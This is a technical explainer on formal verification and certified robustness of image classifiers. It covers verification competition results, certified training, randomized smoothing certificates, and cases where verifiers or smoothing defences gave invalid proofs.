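Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that the result holds for ℓ∞ attacks on ReLU classifiers even when the inputs have limited precision, as image files do. Proving that no adversarial example exists is therefore coNP-complete, which means that one altered image is enough to show that a model is not robust, but a proof of robustness may have to list a huge number of cases.

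These results describe the worst case. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is fast to solve if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. For a given ball, only the unstable ReLUs need splitting, so a large network can be easy to verify at a small radius. Attacks also often do well despite the hardness result. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Marro and Lombardi found that the best result from seven attacks overestimated the exact distance to the decision boundary by only 2% to 5% on average.

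### What verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers each year in VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the 2026 competition had 13 tools, up from seven in the 2025 rankings. The organisers run each tool on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time scores nothing. The organisers then scale the points on each set of instances so that the best tool gets 100. The main track had 24 sets, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

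| Tool | Main methods | Score | Solved, of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bound propagation, branch and bound | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | Bound propagation, mixed-integer programs, branch and bound | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes (bounds that track shared inputs), branch and bound | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search that learns from failed cases | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
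| NNV | Sets of reachable outputs, refined in stages | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, splitting of inputs and ReLUs | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |

Bright, n2v, SuperSimple, ACT, nnenum, SobolBox and Agate followed, in that order. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had also come first in 2025. Vibecheck was new. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vibecheck solved 92% of the main track, compared with 94% for α,β-CROWN, and lost no points for wrong answers.

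Verifiers have improved a lot since the Reluplex paper, which tested 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. In those experiments, checking some properties took days, and other checks never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances based on these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

The competition's networks ranged from synthetic test networks with as few as 100 parameters to VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million. They included convolutional networks, residual networks, small transformers and an object detector. The results below are for six sets of image instances.

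| Networks | Parameters | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples | Undecided | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| Networks trained to be provable | not listed | 27 | 11 | 22 | 63.3% | 55.0% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 61.5% | 55.5% |
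| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 | 100.0% | 88.9% |

These percentages are not verified accuracies. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets and left out images that basic bound propagation could prove robust, so the remaining ones were harder than average. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then bound propagation, proved none of those instances but solved 149 of 150 on a set of malware classifiers.

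A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the vision transformer instances undecided, although those networks are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16. Some of the VGG16 instances allow changes to only a single pixel, so that result is less impressive than the network's size suggests.

### What still defeats them

Verification can take too long even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Before the competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six such networks, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 runs, or 5%. A wide CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255 had the most timeouts, 1,433, which used about 400 hours of computing.

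The timeouts also make it impossible to rank some models by robust accuracy. The wide network had a verified accuracy of 60.28%, but its robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61% if all the undecided images are robust. For a narrower network trained for the same radius, the two figures were 66.04% and 72.62%. The wide network may therefore be the more robust of the two, even though the verifier proved robustness on fewer images.

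Transformers are difficult to verify because they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions. The competition's transformers had only two or three layers, classified about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and were tested against changes of just 1/255. ACT reported proofs for all 200 of these instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This result needs caution because the α,β-CROWN team, which also proposed this set, had removed every image on which a strong PGD attack succeeded. The team warns that the set may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier.

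No tool proved robustness for any instance on the traffic-sign networks. These networks round their internal values to +1 or −1, so a tiny change in one sum can flip the rounded value. The best tool found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances and left nine undecided.

Verification for language is at an even earlier stage. The competition's sentence benchmark uses a language model to turn each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that takes those numbers as input. The benchmark uses a box around the numbers for a set of automatically reworded sentences in place of the ball. A proof covers every point in that box but not the language model, and a rewording that wasn't in the set may fall outside the box.

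## Use verification to judge a defence

If a defence doubles the distance at which an attack succeeds, either the adversarial examples are now further away or the attack has become worse at finding them. A complete verifier can be used to distinguish these cases for any input on which it finishes, because it finds the nearest adversarial example and proves that no other is closer.

### The provably nearest adversarial example

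Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used this idea in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* to test the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues. They trained a small MNIST network with three layers of 24 units, which reached 97% accuracy, and a second version with adversarial training. For each of ten arbitrarily chosen test images, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network classify it as each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 cases per network.

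Each case started with an adversarial example found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, say at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.042. The researchers then used Reluplex, the complete verifier described earlier, to check whether any existed within 0.021. If Reluplex proved that none did, they searched between 0.021 and 0.042 next. If it found one, they searched below 0.021. They kept halving the range until it was narrower than 0.001, which takes six queries in this example.

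Reluplex often ran out of time. It finished 38 of the 90 cases on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one. The table gives the average distances for the 35 cases that finished on both.

| Network | Found by the attack | Proved nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.180 | 0.165 |

Adversarial training therefore multiplied the true average distance by 4.2. The attack alone would have given a factor of 4.3, which is close in this case, but confirming that required the true distances in the last column. If the defence had merely masked its gradients, the attack's distances would have grown while the true ones stayed near 0.039.

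The case-by-case gap between the attack and the optimum averaged about 12% on both networks, which is good evidence that the defence had not overfitted to the attack used in training. But in many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. Misses like these can make an evaluation at a fixed radius wrongly count an image as robust. For example, this happens at radius 0.1 if the nearest adversarial example is at 0.08 and the attack finds one only at 0.12.

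The large misses also clustered by image. When the attack did badly for one target digit, it often did badly for others on the same image, because gradient descent started in the wrong direction. Random restarts didn't help much. Taking a small first step towards the true optimum did, but an attacker can't know where that optimum is.

In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average. An evaluator who tested only those cases would have concluded that the defence was harmful.

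The factor of 4.2 is exact for these 35 cases (to within the search's tolerance), but they are not a random sample. They are the ones Reluplex could finish on both networks, and they seem to have been among the easier ones to attack. On the adversarially trained network, the average distance to the closest adversarial example was 0.165 for these 35 cases and 0.193 for all 81 that Reluplex finished. If we take the closest known adversarial example for each of the 90 cases, the average distance is 0.061 on the other network and 0.203 on the adversarially trained one, a factor of 3.3. This factor is unproven, since a closer example may exist wherever Reluplex timed out.

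### From a small copy to a large network

Carlini, Katz and colleagues argue that the result matters for larger networks, even though nobody deploys one with only 72 hidden units. They reason that a defence that fails on a large problem will probably also fail on a small one, where a verifier can expose the failure. So a defence that provably works on the small problem deserves more confidence on the large one, although the proof doesn't carry over.

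The first step of this argument is weak, because a small problem can be easy for reasons that don't hold in a larger one. In MNIST, for example, most pixels are almost black or almost white, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 undoes most changes smaller than 0.5. If an attacker raises a background pixel from 0.05 to 0.35, rounding returns it to 0. In a colour photograph, many pixels are near the middle of the range, and a change of 8/255 can move one from 0.49 to 0.52. Rounding then turns that small change into a change from 0 to 1, the largest possible. A verifier could therefore correctly prove that rounding protects a small MNIST network, even though the same defence would be useless or harmful on CIFAR-10.

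Something close to this happened with a real defence. According to *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues did not perform much better than simple rounding of this kind. Their method also works on CIFAR-10, but we know that from attacks on CIFAR-10 networks and could not have inferred it from the MNIST result.

Failure on a small copy is not conclusive either. Adversarial training needs a network with enough capacity, so a version with 24 units per layer might fail where a larger one would succeed.

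I think the small copy is more useful as a test of the attack.

If an attack comes close to the proved optimum on an undefended copy of the network but falls far short of it on a defended copy, something in the defence is hindering the attack. The evaluator should fix the attack before using it on the full-sized network.

### Training that makes proofs easier

How a network is trained, as well as its size, affects how hard it is to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. It kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to 600 seconds per image proved robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. For a network of the same design trained to make its robustness provable, the figure was 64.4% on the same images.

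Training for provability, which the field calls certified training, puts part of the verifier inside the training loop. Adversarial training computes the loss at the worst input that an attack finds, so it can underestimate the worst case. Certified training computes the loss from a proved lower bound on the margin, so it can overestimate the worst case. Most current methods combine the two. One of them, CC-IBP, trains on

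(1 − α) · margin at the attacked input + α · interval bound on the margin.

The two-input model from the previous section shows what α does. At ε = 0.4, its true minimum margin is 0.2 and its interval bound is −0.6. If the attack finds the true minimum, the combined margin is 0.12 for α = 0.1 and −0.2 for α = 0.5. With the larger α, training treats this input as an error even though the model is robust there, and keeps changing the weights until the intervals become tighter. Some of those changes make the model worse at telling classes apart.

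Interval bounds are the loosest of the usual bounds, yet they work best in training. De Palma attributes this to their smoothness, since tighter bounds change more abruptly as the network's weights change. After training, developers use a much stronger verifier to count the inputs on which the network is provably robust. This verifier can often find proofs after only a little interval training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) gradually lowered the weight on the interval term in the training loss. Ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Verified accuracy also rose at first, but fell sharply once the weight was too small.

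De Palma, and Melis and colleagues, both recover some of the lost accuracy by training the provable network to imitate an adversarially trained one. In De Palma's experiments at 2/255, this raised average ordinary accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and verified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%.

### How to read the 2026 figures

Ladner and colleagues list a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 83.54% ordinary accuracy, 66.04% verified accuracy and 6.58% timeouts at radius 2/255. For the 10,000 test images, that means:

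- 1,646 that the network gets wrong with no attack;
- 1,092 that it gets right but for which there is an adversarial example;
- 6,604 with a proof of local robustness;
- 658 undecided.

The last two groups give the range for robust accuracy mentioned earlier, 66.04% to 72.62%. The next table compares this network with De Palma's networks. The upper bounds for De Palma's networks come from AutoAttack, and those for this network come from the verifier's counterexamples. The verified figures for adversarial training cover only the first 500 images.

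| Training | Radius | No attack | Upper bound | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (De Palma) | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| Certified (De Palma) | 2/255 | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.60% |
| Certified (Ladner and colleagues) | 2/255 | 83.54% | 72.62% | 66.04% |
| Adversarial (De Palma) | 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| Certified (De Palma) | 8/255 | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.52% |
| Certified (Ladner and colleagues) | 8/255 | 57.19% | 36.83% | 35.49% |

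At 2/255, making a network provable lowers its ordinary accuracy by five to seven percentage points and perhaps reduces its robustness very little. At 8/255, it lowers ordinary accuracy by 21 to 23 points. The proofs are nearly complete at this radius, with only 1.34% timeouts for the network in the last row, but they show that the network is not very robust.

The best accuracy under attack at 8/255 is about 74%, the AutoAttack record that Bartoldson and colleagues set with a far larger network. A new attack could still lower that figure, but it would have to break half of the images the record network still gets right to bring it down to 36.83%, the most that the provable network can have. The record network is probably still the best choice for someone who wants the most robust classifier at this radius, but it can't provide a guarantee for a particular image.

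Progress at 8/255 has also been slow. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cite a verified accuracy of 34.97% for plain interval training in 2021. The best figure Melis and colleagues report for a ReLU network is their own 35.84%. SortNet, which is not a ReLU network and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, reaches 40.39% verified accuracy and 54.84% ordinary accuracy, so some of the difficulty may be specific to ReLU networks.

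Small differences between methods may only reflect how carefully each was tuned. Kaulen and colleagues retuned the 2020 method CROWN-IBP for perturbations of up to 2/255, raising its ordinary accuracy from 71.52% to 76.78% and its verified accuracy from 53.97% to 59.86%. They recommend comparing methods over the whole range of trade-offs between the two accuracies, because a single pair of numbers partly reflects which accuracy the developers prioritised.

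### Attack first, then verify the survivors

An evaluator with a limited computing budget should not start with the verifier, because an attack usually finds an adversarial example much faster. A sensible order is:

1. Fix the model, the radius and a random sample of test images. Count the images that the model gets wrong unaltered.
2. Run strong attacks, adapted to the defence, on the rest. Save every adversarial example.
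3. Try to prove robustness for the survivors with fast bounds, such as linear bound propagation.
4. Run a complete verifier on whatever is left, with a stated time limit per image.
5. If the verifier finds adversarial examples that the attacks missed, look for the reason, improve the attacks and run them again on the undecided images.
6. Report the numbers of images wrong, broken, proved and undecided, along with the time limit.

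The fifth step is still needed after the verifier has corrected the count for the images it settled, because the count for the undecided images depends on the attack alone. If the verifier found adversarial examples for 40 of the 500 surviving images it settled, the attack probably missed some among the undecided images too.

The time limit can often be short. Kaulen and colleagues cut theirs from 1,000 seconds to 100 on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for the networks selected from one training method, and from 1,585 to 227 hours for those selected from another. The same networks still offered the best trade-offs. A shorter limit can only lower verified accuracy, so the result remains a valid lower bound. An evaluator who wants to narrow the interval for one network may still need the longer limit.

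### Large networks and unfinished proofs

Carlini and colleagues wrote in their 2019 guidelines that proofs are preferable to heuristic evidence, but that verifying even a modestly sized network was often intractable. They also wrote that the best heuristic defences often had far better estimated robustness than the provable ones. Both points still hold at 8/255. No verifier could analyse the record network as Reluplex analysed the 72-unit one, so an evaluator of such a defence has to rely on adaptive attacks and can use verification only on smaller copies.

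A developer can also choose a network that is easier to verify, though this lowers accuracy, as shown above. Kaulen and colleagues want researchers to aim for networks that can be verified with little compute, instead of raising the time limit to gain a few more proofs.

As with the wide network in the competition, a low verified accuracy may reflect the verifier's limits. De Palma's adversarially trained network at 2/255 has a verified accuracy of 1.2%, but its robust accuracy could be anywhere from there to about 73%, and the attacks suggest it is nearer the top of that range. The evaluator can say that the certified network has a guarantee on most images and the adversarially trained network has one on almost none.

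### From tested images to new ones

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues also object that a proof covers one image and its norm ball, while users care about untested images. They conclude that these defences are not provably correct in the way a cryptographic algorithm can be.

That is true, but a random sample still supports an estimate. If a verifier proves robustness for a share v of n randomly drawn images, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the share it would prove among all images from the same source is

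v ± 1.96 · √( v(1 − v)/n ).

For v = 66.04% and n = 10,000, this gives 65.1% to 67.0%. For the upper bound of 72.62%, it gives 71.7% to 73.5%. Robust accuracy on new images from this source is therefore between 65.1% and 73.5%, with at least about 95% confidence. Sampling adds about one point at each end, while the undecided images account for 6.58 points, so spending more computing time on those images would narrow the range more than testing additional ones. With only 100 images and 66 proofs, the interval for the verified share alone would run from 57% to 75%, and testing more images would help more.

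The formula fails when the count is close to zero. Melis and colleagues report the verified accuracy of their adversarially trained networks as approximately 0% because the verifier verified none of the first ten images. If it could verify 25.9% of all images, it would still verify none in a random sample of ten 5% of the time. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, De Palma's adversarially trained network had a verified accuracy of 17.4% on 500 images. At that rate, a random sample of ten would include no verifiable images about 15% of the time.

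The sample also has to be random, and the first images in a file may not be. De Palma reports a verified accuracy of 5.6% for a certified network on the first 500 images of ImageNet64, a reduced-size version of ImageNet. If those images were a random sample, the confidence interval would be about 4% to 8%. But six networks trained in the same way averaged 14.12% over the whole test set. Sorting the images by class would explain such a gap. On CIFAR-10, the first 500 images gave nearly the same result as the whole set (64.4% and 64.60%).

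Developers can bias results even on a random sample if they use that sample to choose their training settings. Kaulen and colleagues call this "clearly problematic" but common in certified training, and they did it in their main experiments to keep their results comparable. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search using images set aside from the training data. At 2/255, the resulting networks had worse trade-offs on the test set for every method. Having fewer training images may explain part of the loss, but trying 300 settings and keeping those that score best on the test images inevitably inflates the scores somewhat. The confidence interval above does not account for this inflation, and it does not apply to photographs from a different source.

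The user can run the verifier on each new image when it arrives. Suppose an attacker has changed a photograph x into x', at a distance of at most ε. If the verifier proves that the model's answer is the same throughout the ball of radius ε around x', then the model gives that answer at x too, so the attacker's change didn't affect the answer. The proof doesn't require the true label, and it doesn't show that the answer is right. This method needs a proof for every image the system receives, which is practical only if fast bounds can usually verify the network.

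## Certify large models by randomized smoothing

Verifiers have to bound the values of the units inside a network, which takes too long for most large models. Randomized smoothing avoids this by certifying a smoothed classifier built from the original network, which is called the base classifier. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs the base classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer.

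Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and p the probability that the base classifier gives the top class on a noisy copy. If p is more than one half, no change with an ℓ2 norm below

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

alters the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64.

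### Why a small change cannot swing the vote

Suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies land where the base classifier gives a different answer. To certify the prediction, we need to know how far the top class's share could fall, given only that it was p in the original cloud.

In the worst case, all the other answers lie on the side towards which the cloud moves, behind a flat boundary at right angles to the move. That boundary must be σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from the image, because a share p of the cloud lies in front of it. After the move, the share in front is

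Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ).

With a flat boundary, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, moving the input by 0.3 lowers the share to 75%, and moving it by 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Every other base classifier with the same p keeps at least as large a share, so the real network does too, whatever its size or design. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone, because the network's boundary might be flat.

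The linear model from the noise tests, with its 3,072 equal weights and margin of 0.01, is such a case. Noise as small as the attack almost never flipped its answer, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 flips it on about 13% of copies. The formula then gives a radius of 0.55, which is exactly the model's ℓ2 distance to an error. Accuracy under noise is weak evidence that the network itself is robust, but with enough noise it proves that the vote over noisy copies is robust within a radius.

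### Estimating p from samples

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the commonest answer as the candidate class.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate. Reusing the first 100 would bias the count, because they helped to choose the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
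4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

If 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate class, the lower bound is about 0.900 and the radius 0.64. With 903 of 1,000 copies, the bound drops to 0.871 and the radius to 0.57.

The number of samples also limits the largest certifiable radius. If all n samples agree, the lower bound at failure probability 0.001 is 0.001^(1/n). The table gives the resulting radius for σ = 0.5.

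| Samples, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Even a base classifier that gives the same answer for every image can't be certified beyond this radius, so a claim of radius 2.5 at σ = 0.5 from 100,000 samples must contain a mistake.

The formula is a special case of a more general one,

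radius = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where p_A is a lower bound for the top class and p_B an upper bound for every other class. The common form assumes that one rival gets all the remaining votes. With 45% for the top class and at most 20% for any rival, the common form abstains, while the general one gives 0.18 at σ = 0.5.

### What to check in a smoothing certificate

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. If a developer certifies that classifier but deploys the base network, which needs only one run per image, the product has no guarantee. The deployed system has to add the same noise and take the vote, though it needs far fewer samples to classify an image than to certify one. On an ImageNet model, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an image but only 0.15 seconds to classify one with 100 samples.

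The prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close to call. On ordinary ImageNet images this happened 12% of the time with 100 samples and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it happen much more often without leaving the certified ball. In the worst case for σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a change of 0.6 leaves the top class with 53% of the votes. With 100 samples, the procedure needs at least 67 votes for one class to answer, so it would almost always abstain. If a refusal would harm the user, the developer should certify a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a clear lead. In this example, the top class keeps at least 75% of the votes within a radius of 0.30, and the procedure answers about 97% of the time with 100 samples.

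Abstentions also count as failures in the reported accuracy. Suppose the procedure abstains on 100 of 1,000 test images, gets 250 wrong, and gets 650 right, 500 of them with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is then 500/1,000, or 50%. Excluding the abstentions from the total would raise it to 500/900, or about 56%.

Each certificate also has a chance of failure. At 0.1% per image, an average of up to ten in 10,000 certificates could be wrong. A developer who wants 99.9% confidence in all 10,000 at once can divide the failure probability allowed for each image by 10,000. There is little reason not to do this, since it lowers the largest radius at σ = 0.5 only from 1.91 to 1.80.

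### Why the method is weak for ℓ∞

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 ball, but many robustness claims concern an ℓ∞ ball. A change of ε in each of d pixel values has an ℓ2 norm of ε√d, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 2.9 brightness levels out of 255 on a CIFAR-10 image, and less than half a level on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

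To certify 8/255 on the larger image, a developer would need an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 samples agreed, σ would have to be about 3.2, which is more than three times the range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise much under such heavy noise.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a large family of noise distributions, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. Gaussian noise comes close to this limit, so other distributions in the family can't do much better.

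Cohen and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that a higher-resolution image stays readable under more noise. If doubling the image's width and height lets the developer double σ, the ℓ2 radius doubles, but so does √d. The ℓ∞ radius then stays the same instead of shrinking, but is still far below 8/255.

### Denoisers, and results up to 2026

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) describes this mismatch, which grows with the number of pixels. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224 by 224 colour image has a Euclidean length of about 194, while the certified radius is at most 1.91 with 100,000 samples. An ordinary network is not trained on such noisy images and often misclassifies them, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images.

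*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The proof still holds because it assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the denoiser and network together can be treated as one. But certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was 33%, compared with 49% for the 2019 method.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. They picked the diffusion step whose noise level matched σ and removed all the noise in one pass. This was faster than the usual many-step process and gave better accuracy, probably because each extra step adds new noise and can lose information about the image. At radius 0.5 they reached a certified accuracy of 71.1%, 14 points above the previous best, without training anything. Better attacks can't lower a correctly certified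 figure the way they repeatedly lowered DiffPure's accuracy.

A diffusion model still estimates some of the noise incorrectly, so the denoised image differs from the images the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for noise that misleads the classifier after denoising, and train the classifier on the resulting images (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*). The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius.

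| Work | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

With only 100 images, the 95% confidence interval around 74% runs from about 65% to 83%, so the last row is not clear evidence of an improvement at radius 0.5. The gains at larger radii are more convincing. When Hedayatnia and colleagues reran the 2022 method without fine-tuning, they got 62% at radius 0.5 instead of 71.1%. They used a smaller classifier, which may explain part of the gap.

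On CIFAR-10, the better method depends on the radius. Carlini and colleagues (2022), after fine-tuning, reached a certified accuracy of 79.3% at radius 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5, compared with 69.6% and 62.8% for Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025). At radius 1.0, Hedayatnia and colleagues did better, with 46.6% against 35.5%.

A network with a built-in Lipschitz bound needs no sampling, and its certificate holds with certainty. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes one with two billion parameters that reached 22.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.0. That is well below the smoothing results, so certainty still requires giving up a lot of accuracy at this scale.

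Results that use the best σ for each radius combine several models, but a user can deploy only one. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) gives CIFAR-10 figures for individual noise levels, using the 2022 method with 10,000 samples per image.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 28.58% | 11.22% | 0% |
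| 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 19.34% | 10.30% | 4.89% |

The zeros come from the sample limit. At σ = 0.25, 10,000 samples can't certify more than 0.80.

Sun and colleagues therefore choose σ separately for each image. The ordinary proof assumes that σ stays fixed, but an attacker who perturbs the image might also change the choice of σ. To address this, they choose σ with a second smoothed classifier and certify that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and each certificate gets half of the failure probability. The proof has a machine-checkable version in Lean. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1.

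On ImageNet, their single model reached certified accuracies of 60.6%, 48.0%, 33.6% and 17.0% at radii 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. It beat an earlier method with adjustable noise at all but the largest of these radii. But in their own table, the plain 2022 method with σ fixed at 0.5 did better up to 1.5, with 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%. The single model did better only at 2.0, which is beyond the sample limit for σ = 0.5.

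*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up in certification from passing the noise through a locally linear version of the model. An evaluator should check that such a certificate covers the real model and not only the linear approximation. The paper's main accuracy figures are for ℓ1 changes, so they shouldn't be compared directly with the ℓ2 figures above.

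### A correction from September 2026

AuditVotes, a recent smoothing defence, drops noisy copies on which the network is unsure, meaning those whose highest class probability is 0.9 or less, and estimates p from the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this makes the radius invalid.

Suppose the filter drops 90,000 of 100,000 copies, and one class gets 9,000 of the 10,000 that remain. The estimate of p is about 0.9, but only 9% of all copies both passed the filter and got that class. When an attacker changes the image, the number of copies that pass the filter also changes, and the proof doesn't account for that.

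In one of their examples, the input is a single number and σ is 1. The filter drops copies between −1 and 1, and the classifier assigns class 0 to copies below −1 and class 1 to copies above 1. At the input −0.1, 18.4% of copies fall below −1 and 13.6% above 1. Class 0 has 57.6% of the kept copies, so the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. That radius is too large, because the vote is tied at the input 0, which is 0.1 away, and class 1 wins beyond it.

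The fix is to count the dropped copies in the total and use the general formula, which gives ½ · (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = ½ · (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1, the exact distance. The predictions stay the same, and the calculation needs no extra runs of the model.

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, the AuditVotes calculation gives a certified accuracy of 60.07%, but the corrected calculation gives 32.02%. Smoothing the same network without the filter gives 39.17%, so the filter made the certified result worse.

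Khilji and colleagues also looked for label changes inside the claimed radii and confirmed them for 12 of 128 images chosen without looking at the model's output. A smoothing method with a failure probability of 0.1% may produce an occasional bad certificate, but these failures make up more than 9% of the sample, and the search may have missed others.

The usual formula still holds if the kept copies form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The example above shows that a confidence filter can leave two separate regions instead. Unless the developer has proved that the region is convex, or has another proof that covers the filter, the code should divide by the number of copies drawn, not the number kept.

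## Check that the proof holds for the running model

Verified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy only if every proof behind it is correct and applies to the deployed program. The verifier may have a bug, or its rounding errors may produce a bound that is too high. Even a correct verifier usually analyses a mathematical description of the network, and the deployed program may compute something slightly different.

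### Bugs in verifiers

In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported a proof for every instance in a set of vision transformers proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, explain that nobody could refute this at the time because the rules counted a proof as wrong only if another tool produced a valid counterexample, and no tool found one for any instance.

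The α,β-CROWN team later helped to show that Marabou was unsound on these networks. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023), Marabou passed the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which could then report that no counterexample existed on instances where one was expected.

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark to catch such errors. They trained networks with counterexamples at known places, so any reported proof for those inputs must be false. Zimmermann and colleagues had planted adversarial examples that a good attack should find, but these had to stay hidden, because most verifiers run a quick attack before they try to prove anything. The procedure for each network was:

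1. Generate ten random inputs with random labels. For each, choose a point near a corner of its norm ball, where every input value has moved by at least 98% of the radius.
2. Train the network to give the wrong class at that point, but aim for a margin of only 0.01, because attacks find larger errors more easily.
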